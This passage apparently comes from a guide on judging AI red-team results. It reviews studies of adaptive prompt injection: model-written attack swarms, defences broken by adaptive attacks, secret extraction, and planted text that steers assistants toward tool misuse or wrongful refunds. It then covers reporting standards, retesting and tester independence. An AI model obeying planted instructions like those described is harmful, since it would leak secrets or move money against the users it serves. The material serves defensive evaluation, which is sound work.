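In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured how much a clean result depends on the attacker. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an attacker plants text to make an assistant use an unrelated tool. In the main comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks written by three weaker models in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts per scenario. It resisted in 87 when the strongest model wrote the attacks, and in 66 when that model had up to 320 attempts. A tester could truthfully have reported any of these three results,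 depending on the attacking model and the number of attempts.

These figures don't estimate how often attacks would succeed against a real product. The researchers had switched off Google's separate defences, and they planted instructions for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse.

Tests that use only a fixed list of known attacks are especially weak evidence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' tests. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against two defences that rely on the wording of the prompt, the success rate was as low as 1% with standard attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*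 (2026) reports a similar gap on a small model, where defences that looked strong against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

However, Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, rather than how much effort it would take. A defence that fails after thousands of attempts may still protect the shop from a customer who has only a weekend to attack it, particularly if the shop limits attempts and notices repeated failures.

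A client can trust a clean result more if ordinary software, rather than the model, stopped the attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a check in the application's code, which inspected each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can catch only what its developers know to look for. It also would not stop a wrongful refund, because that requires a check in the payment software.

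Sometimes an attack fails because the tester's tool doesn't work. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack that made no progress against most of the set-ups tested. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour, because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and it limits its claims to fixed attacks. A tester can reduce this doubt by running the same tool against a deliberately weakened copy of the assistant. If the tool fails there too, its failure against the real assistant is very weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

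### What the report must state

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found no standard for what a red team should disclose. They propose that reports include at least the resources used, whether the exercise met the goals set beforehand, the repairs that followed, and any other evaluations of the same system. They also want reports to name significant risks that the team knowingly left untested.

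To check the claims in a report on an LLM application, readers also need the recorded configuration, the number of attempts at each attack, and an account of how much the testers revised failed attacks. If a model wrote the attacks, the report should name it, since Kurakin and colleagues got very different results by changing only the attacking model.

The report should also list every defence that the client switched off and give separate results with that defence on and off. It should separately count the runs that the provider blocked.

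The report should explain why the testers did not cover each area they left out. The client may have excluded it, a supplier may have refused consent, or the testers may have run out of time. An area missed for lack of time is an obvious place to start the next assessment. If the client excluded an area, someone should ask why.

The tester should also give the client the exact text of any successful attack, in a restricted appendix. One of the Comet exploits contained accidental spelling mistakes. When Trail of Bits corrected them, the assistant recognised the planted message as fraudulent and ignored it. A developer who retyped the message without the mistakes could have concluded that the flaw had been fixed.

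The shop's report might summarize a clean result like this: "Between 11 and 20 January 2027, two testers ran 12 attacks 50 times each against a copy of the assistant, with every filter on. No run produced a wrongful refund. The testers did not attack the live assistant or the payment company's system." A manager who reads only the summary would then see the test's limits. If the summary said only "No critical issues found", the manager could not tell whether the testers had done all this or had just spent an afternoon trying old jailbreaks in the chat window.

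### How long does a result last?

A result can be out of date before the product reaches customers. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that Meta's developers were still changing the code and might launch a different version from the one reviewed. Hess and colleagues advised further reviews as the system developed and suggested these could be narrower than the first.

How long a result stays valid depends on what stopped the attack. If the shop's payment software rejects refunds to the wrong customer, the result should still hold if the model changes. If the attack failed only because the model did not request the refund, the result applies only to that model with that prompt.

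Resistance can differ greatly between models. Against the strongest attacker, with 150 attempts allowed, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3 of the 100 scenarios and its successor, 3.7 Flash, in 31. Changing models can also lower resistance. If a shop replaced Gemini 4 Argon with one of the three open-weight models in the same comparison, perhaps to save money, resistance would fall from 87 scenarios to 5 or fewer.

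These changes should trigger a retest:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model, or the client switches to another | The new model may follow planted text more readily | Every attack that only the model had stopped |
| The client adds a tool or widens a permission | An injection that was harmless may now cost money | New attacks aimed at the tool, and old ones that changed the assistant's behaviour without doing harm |
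| The client edits the system prompt or a filter | One sentence can remove a protection | A short set of earlier attacks, and some ordinary customer requests |
| The assistant starts reading a new source, such as product reviews | More people can write to the model | Attacks through that source |
| The client changes the software behind a tool | A developer may have removed a check by accident | Direct calls to the tool |
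| The client repairs a finding | The repair may stop only one wording | The original attack and several new versions |

The shop can automate much of this. Repeating all 600 runs would cost about $66 in model fees, at the budgeted 11 cents per conversation. The shop could repeat them whenever the provider announces a new version, and once a month to catch unannounced changes. But the old attacks test only for the weaknesses they were designed to find, so when the shop adds a tool, a person must work out how someone might misuse it.

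A clean result also loses value over time even if the product doesn't change, because attackers get better tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 79 scenarios when Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the attacks, but in only 31 when Gemini 4 Argon wrote them. The shop should put an expiry date on any result that depends on the model's own resistance. For an assistant that can pay out money, that date should probably be no more than a year away, and the release of a much stronger public model would be a good reason to test sooner.

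### Is AI red teaming security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI red teaming came close to security theatre when companies and governments presented it as an answer to every risk. Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. The researchers reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

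The six exercises had little in common. Many had vague goals, and some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harmful output because it was easy to produce. Specific examples of the testers' findings were published for only three exercises. Every exercise uncovered problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked. Feffer and colleagues warned that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process".

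In all six cases, the testing revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and the study did not conclude that it was useless. The study relied on what companies had made public, so the developers may have done more than it could show.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and answered it with cases from Microsoft's work, many of them attacks on complete products. These cases are good evidence that red teams find real flaws, but weaker evidence of how thorough the work usually is, because the team was testing its own company's products and chose which cases to describe.

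The WhatsApp and ExpressAI reports answer one of the criticisms better, because in each the reviewers checked the repairs and listed the findings that the client had not fixed. A developer who repairs a flaw may have good reason to release the product, so the fact that nobody withheld a model is not a strong objection by itself. The shop could instead ask what it changed because of the test. If the testers found serious problems and the shop changed nothing, the test was only for show.

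*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) instead argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models and that red teaming is only a small part of the tools a developer needs. The WhatsApp and ExpressAI reviews have almost the opposite problem, since they examined the surrounding system closely and the model's behaviour very little. Either kind of test can be useful, but it gives false assurance when the client cites it as proof of something the testers never examined.

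### When the client pays the tester

The client usually chooses the testing firm, pays it, sets the scope and decides who sees the report. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and the client can leave its weakest component out of the test.

According to a growing literature described in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026), outside evidence is credible only if evaluators can examine a model independently of its developer. Yet developers decide who gets access and in what form. Commissioned testers typically get far better access than independent ones, such as the source code provided for the WhatsApp and ExpressAI reviews, but the client chooses the questions they investigate.

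Testers whom the client doesn't pay can also have a stake in the result. Brave was developing its own AI browsing assistant when it published the flaw in Comet. Other people could check whether the attack worked, so Brave's stake doesn't discredit the finding. A result that reports no flaws is harder to check, so the tester's independence matters more.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes borrowing safeguards from finance and information security for audits of the largest AI companies. These include public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to an audited company, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. It also cites AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. A register would be excessive for a shop's ten-day test, but the report could easily disclose what other work the firm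 does for the shop, who chose the exclusions, and whether the shop asked for changes to the draft.

Publishing the scope lets readers find gaps. A business customer who reads ExpressAI's list of work packages can see that prompt injection is missing and ask ExpressVPN whether somebody else has tested for it.

Disclosure does not stop a client from commissioning three tests and publishing only the most flattering report. To prevent this, the contract could require the client to give its business customers a summary of the test, whatever the outcome. The tester should write the summary and include the dates, scope, exclusions and number of findings at each severity. The client could correct errors and withhold technical details until it has fixed the problems, but it should not be able to delete an exclusion from the summary.

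Hiring a second firm is another common safeguard and can catch flaws the first firm missed. It is less useful if the client asks both firms the same narrow question. Meta paid for two long reviews of its message summaries, but neither was meant to test whether a hostile message could change a summary's content.
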